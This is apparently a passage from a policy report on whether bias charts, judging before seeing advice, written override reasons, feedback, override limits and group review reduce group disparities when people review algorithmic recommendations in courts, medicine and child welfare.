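### Showing reviewers that the model may be biased

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether warning people about an AI's bias makes their own decisions fairer. They recruited 48 Americans online, none of them parole experts, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant granted or denied parole to a series of candidates. The researchers built the candidates' profiles from the COMPAS data, added photographs of faces, and copied each criminal history across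 races and sexes so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each fact about a candidate contributed to it.

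The recommendations and charts did not come from a real AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they were right half the time for each group, and they produced the charts with a random number generator. Half of the charts showed high bias and half showed low bias.

The table gives the average size of a participant's gap in each condition, in percentage points. A false positive here means denying parole to someone who did not reoffend.

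| Gap between groups | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share denied parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| False positive rate, by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| False negative rate, by race | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

All of these differences between conditions were statistically significant except the difference in false negative rates. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants followed the recommendation 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, not a significant change.

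Much of the fall in the gaps may come from differences in the number of decisions per condition. Someone working alone judged only four candidates of each race. Being right about three Black candidates and two white ones would give them a gap of 25 points, as would the reverse. Because the researchers averaged the gaps without regard to direction, chance gaps in opposite directions did not cancel out. If every participant were right 60% of the time about both races, chance alone would produce average accuracy gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The gaps by race that Daish and colleagues found were no larger than these.

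They report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant problem from the unequal numbers. But the gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, even though the chart concerned only ethnic bias and nobody had mentioned sex bias to the participants. We would expect this if longer series of decisions produced smaller gaps by themselves.

Small numbers may also explain another apparent benefit. On average, 45% of a participant's parole denials were correct when they worked alone, compared with 63% when they had the chart. But half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended, and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials taken together must have been correct. The 45% average is probably low because it is hard to calculate a rate for someone who denied parole to only a few people.

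If the chart had a real effect, the effect did not come from accurate information about the AI, because the chart contained none. A reminder that decisions can be biased might work as well and would be easier to use. Participants rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 without it. They correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A parole board might react differently from 48 online participants whose decisions had no consequences. A better test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition and use a model with a real bias.

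Experiments with professionals give little reason to expect explanations to help much. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make professionals more sceptical of the discriminatory model. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour in which systematically biased predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

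Training may not be enough either. Bihorac also describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Afterwards, those who could consult an AI with errors planted in half its suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether the physicians given the flawed AI would have done worse without it.

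### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

Reducing deference does not necessarily reduce errors. In a trial that Schlicker and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. According to Bihorac, recording their own judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. The trial measured errors but not differences between groups of patients, so it does not show whether recording a judgement first affects those differences.

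In a separate trial with 70 American physicians, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges found a possible drawback of showing the AI the physician's view. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. A prejudiced reviewer who shares a first impression with a language model may therefore get it back as an apparently independent opinion. Software can prevent this by recording the reviewer's view without showing it to the model.

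Having reviewers judge a case before they see the score should narrow a group gap if the score is biased, but widen it if the reviewer is. Suppose the final estimate gives the reviewer's own view a weight of 0.8 if the reviewer judges first and 0.5 if the score comes first. If the reviewer overestimates group B's risk by 10 points and the score is fair, the final estimate is 8 points too high when the reviewer judges first and 5 points too high when the score comes first. If instead the score is 10 points too high and the reviewer is fair, the errors are 2 points and 5 points, respectively. The Douglas County caseworkers, who saw the score late, explained away the scores they disliked.

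### Written reasons for overrides

Kentucky's experience suggests that requiring judges to give a reason for overriding a recommendation does little if almost any reason is accepted. Judges could override with a phrase such as "flight risk", and they often did. No similar group of judges was free to override without giving a reason, so this was not a test of written reasons, and the racial gap might have grown even more without the rule.

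A stricter rule could require the judge to cite a specific fact that the model does not use, such as a recent threat to a witness. An auditor could then check whether the fact was true and whether the judge overlooked similar facts about defendants from another group. But the auditor would still not detect a judge who looks harder for such facts in Black defendants' files.

Writing down reasons may also change how people think. Bihorac reports a study of Chinese medical students that compared an AI that gave answers with one that only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the students lost access to the tools, 24.6% of those who had started with the questions alone correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those without AI. The analysis included 389 of the 496 randomized students, and it concerned learning,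 not prejudice. But explaining a decision to an auditor may also encourage people to look for a defensible reason after they have decided.

Requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the model, whether the model is right or wrong. In an earlier example, a score wrongly recommended detention for 20% of the harmless defendants in each group, and a judge's overrides changed this to 19% for group A and 27% for group B. If the paperwork deterred half of every kind of override, the rates would be 19.5% and 23.5%, and the gap would fall from 8 percentage points to 4. In Allegheny County, where the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap than the workers did, the same rule would probably widen the gap. An agency could avoid this pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the model.

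Judges and caseworkers can reasonably object that some relevant impressions are hard to put into words, and that writing reasons takes time from other cases. But reasons have value beyond accuracy, because a defendant can't contest an unexplained change to a recommendation the way they can contest a claim like "he threatened a witness on Tuesday."

### Feedback on a reviewer's own gaps

Reviewers may not know that they treat groups differently. A judge sees one defendant at a time, and the professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed said they rarely learned how their decisions turned out. Regular feedback could show each reviewer their override rates or error rates by group. None of the experiments on judges, screeners or hiring professionals described earlier tested such feedback, so its effect in those settings is uncertain.

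The figures would often be too noisy to help an individual. Suppose a judge wrongly detains 20% of harmless defendants in both groups, and the report covers 100 harmless defendants from each. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, so the report could easily show an 8-point gap by chance, and the judge might spend months correcting a bias he does not have. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take about 500 harmless defendants from each group.

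A real court can't observe which of the people a judge detained would have been harmless if released, a problem known as selective labels. Feedback based on override rates avoids that problem but can make a judge's better information look like bias. Feedback based on arrests can lead a judge to repeat the police's bias. A reviewer who feels pressure to close a gap in decisions between groups can do so by treating the favored group more harshly, which helps neither group.

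These problems are less serious when the institution has reliable answers. A platform could give moderators posts that people who know the dialect have already judged, and explain each mistake soon afterwards. This would help moderators who misunderstand the dialect more than those who understand the post but dislike its author. Moderators who can spot the test posts might also be careful only with those.

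### Limiting overrides to people with a good record

The strongest argument for limiting overrides is that only about a tenth of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. If a court could identify those judges, it could let them override freely and require the others to follow the algorithm's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues did not test such a rule.

A court would find it difficult to identify the judges who are more accurate than the algorithm. Suppose 10 of 100 judges are more accurate, and a review of past cases approves 80% of them but also 10% of the other 90. The court would then allow overrides by 8 judges who are more accurate than the algorithm and 9 who are not. A stricter review would exclude more judges of both kinds. The court would also have to check results for each group, since a judge can be more accurate than the algorithm overall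 but less accurate about a small minority.

Judges' track records also go out of date. A judge who is not allowed to override cannot show improvement unless the court notes what the judge would have decided. Meanwhile, a defendant with an unusual reason for release might have it considered only if they happened to be assigned a judge who is allowed to act on it.

Judges would object that their duty is to decide the case in front of them, and that a rule binding some of them to a formula gives its designers power without responsibility. This objection is stronger in sentencing than in bail systems where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Limits on overrides may also conflict with legal duties of human oversight, under which overseers should be able to reject a system's output.

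A milder version lets anyone propose an override but requires a colleague's approval, as Allegheny County did for its mandatory flags. A court could require approval only for overrides that make a decision harsher. Judges could still show mercy or correct a mistake that hurts the defendant without approval, though a prejudiced judge could reserve that mercy for defendants of one race.

### Deciding in groups

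Daish and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups reduced the influence of social bias and made more accurate decisions. They also note that a cohesive group can put agreement ahead of accuracy. Results from the Colorado child-welfare trial suggest that larger teams may help, but the trial did not test this.

Requiring two reviewers to agree on an override blocks both justified and prejudiced overrides. Suppose each reviewer alone would make 60% of the overrides that the facts justify and 20% of those that only prejudice supports. If they judge independently, together they will make 36% of the justified overrides and 4% of the prejudiced ones. If they share a prejudice and object to the same people, they will still make 20% of the prejudiced overrides, and the second reviewer will mostly have blocked justified ones.

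Reviewers on a panel are more likely to judge independently if each records a view before the discussion, so that a junior caseworker does not repeat a supervisor's view. But a panel takes more of everyone's time, and a family that needs an urgent decision may not be able to wait for a meeting. Splitting a decision among several people can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. An agency could use panels only for proposed overrides and let one person handle the cases where the reviewer and the model agree, but it would then miss any bias the two share.
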